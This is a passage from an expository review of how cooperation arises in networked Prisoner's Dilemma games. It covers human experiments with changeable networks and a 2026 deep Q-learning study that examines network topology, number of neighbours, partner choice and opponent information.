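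An experiment could distinguish these explanations by hiding neighbours' payoffs from players on a ring where b/c exceeds k. If cooperation remained stable, imitation of successful neighbours could not explain it.

### Choosing one's neighbours

People cooperate more reliably when they can leave defectors. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, compared networks that players could change often, networks they could change only occasionally and networks they could not control. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reports that 800 volunteers took part. Cooperation remained high when players could change links often but failed when they could do so only occasionally. Players preferred to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

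In this experiment b/c was 2 and players had 3.25 neighbours on average, so a fixed network would not have satisfied the condition. Players also did not see what their neighbours earned, so they could not have imitated others based on payoffs. A more likely reason for the high cooperation is that players who defected lost future partners. This resembles repetition, except that a player can punish a defector by leaving, without having to defect against every neighbour, including the cooperative ones.

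The chance to change partners also affects how people respond to each other. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013), Jordan, Rand and colleagues found that when links could change, players' decisions to start cooperating did not depend on how their current neighbours behaved. They suggest that players were trying to attract better partners. Selfishness was still contagious, perhaps because cooperators were willing to retaliate even when it hurt them. An Ising model would have difficulty representing this because its links are fixed and one coupling sets how strongly a spin responds to neighbours in either state.

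### Agents that learn from their own payoffs

Reinforcement learning offers another way to model these choices. A learner tries different actions and gradually favours those that have brought high rewards, without having to know the rewards others receive. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) simulated moody conditional cooperators whose tendencies changed under various rules. Reinforcement learning was the only rule that reproduced all the experimental results, with or without random changes to the players' tendencies. Under the death-birth rule, even a small rate of random change made cooperation on lattices unstable.

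In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 artificial agents with deep Q-learning. Each agent had its own small neural network, which estimated the long-run value of cooperating and defecting. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b/c = 5, shifted and rescaled to T = 0.3, R = 0.2, P = −0.2 and S = −0.3. In every round, each agent played one randomly chosen neighbour after seeing that opponent's last move. It chose the action with the higher estimated value 95% of the time and picked at random otherwise. The agents discounted future payoffs by 1% per round.

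They ran the agents for 100,000 rounds on 100 networks of each of three types, and measured how many games in the last 100 rounds ended in mutual defection. The clearest pattern involved the average path length, which is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, averaged over all pairs:

| Network | Longer paths | Shorter paths |
|---|---|---|
| Random links | | Over 80% mutual defection below 2.5 links, with one exception |
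| Ring with some links moved at random | Under 60% above 3.5 links | Reaches over 90% below 3 links |
| Grown network with hubs | Under 60% above 3 links | Often over 80% below 2.5 links |

Agents with more neighbours also defected more. On random networks, most runs ended with every agent defecting once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded 20%, which corresponds to about six neighbours per agent.

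Son and colleagues explain the effect of extra neighbours through reciprocity. An agent that repeatedly meets opponents who play tit-for-tat learns to cooperate, because steady cooperation against them is worth 20 in total and constant defection −19.5. With more neighbours, an agent is less likely to meet the same kind of opponent twice in a row, which has a similar effect to valuing future payoffs less. Cooperating and defecting against tit-for-tat would be equally good if agents valued each future payoff at only 20% of the one before, which is the Nash threshold c/b for the repeated donation game.

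That argument does not cover the rings, where moving links left the average number of neighbours at four. Son and colleagues propose that defection spreads faster there when paths are shorter. Speed alone seems a weak explanation for differences that remain after 100,000 rounds among 32 agents. Moving links also breaks up triangles and gives some agents more neighbours than others, and the experiment does not separate these effects from path length. The b/c condition does not help much here because it assumes imitation, and because the ratio it requires for 32 players with four neighbours each is exactly 5, the same ratio the agents faced.

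A second set of experiments let the agents choose their opponents. All 32 were linked to each other, and a separate learning system selected a partner on the basis of the candidates' last one, five or ten moves. In some runs, agents could also recognise individual opponents by a number. There were 20 runs of 200,000 rounds for each combination:

| What agents knew about opponents | Share of games with mutual cooperation at the end |
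|---|---|
| Last move only | Mutual cooperation prevalent, reached within about 50,000 rounds |
| Last five or ten moves | No significant difference, but reached after about 100,000 rounds |
| Last move and identity | Under 30% |
| Last five or ten moves and identity | Over 50% |

Fully linked agents with random opponents had ended up defecting, so choosing partners had a large effect, as it did among people. A record of five or ten moves delayed the spread of cooperation, because defectors could use it to find unconditional cooperators and avoid agents who would retaliate. Knowing opponents' identities also hurt cooperation when agents knew only the last move, because a defector had to learn how to exploit just one chosen victim, while a popular cooperator had to learn how to respond to many opponents. With longer records, agents depended less on identities, and cooperation recovered.

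These agents behave most like conditional cooperators. They cannot imitate successful neighbours, because they never see anyone else's payoff. Logit players compare only immediate payoffs and would favour defection against every opponent, whereas these agents can learn to cooperate because it raises their later payoffs. Unlike logit players, they also choose at random in 5% of games however much they stand to lose. An agent's only input is its opponent's last move, so it can learn tit-for-tat but not the moody conditional cooperation found in people, which also depends on the player's own last move.
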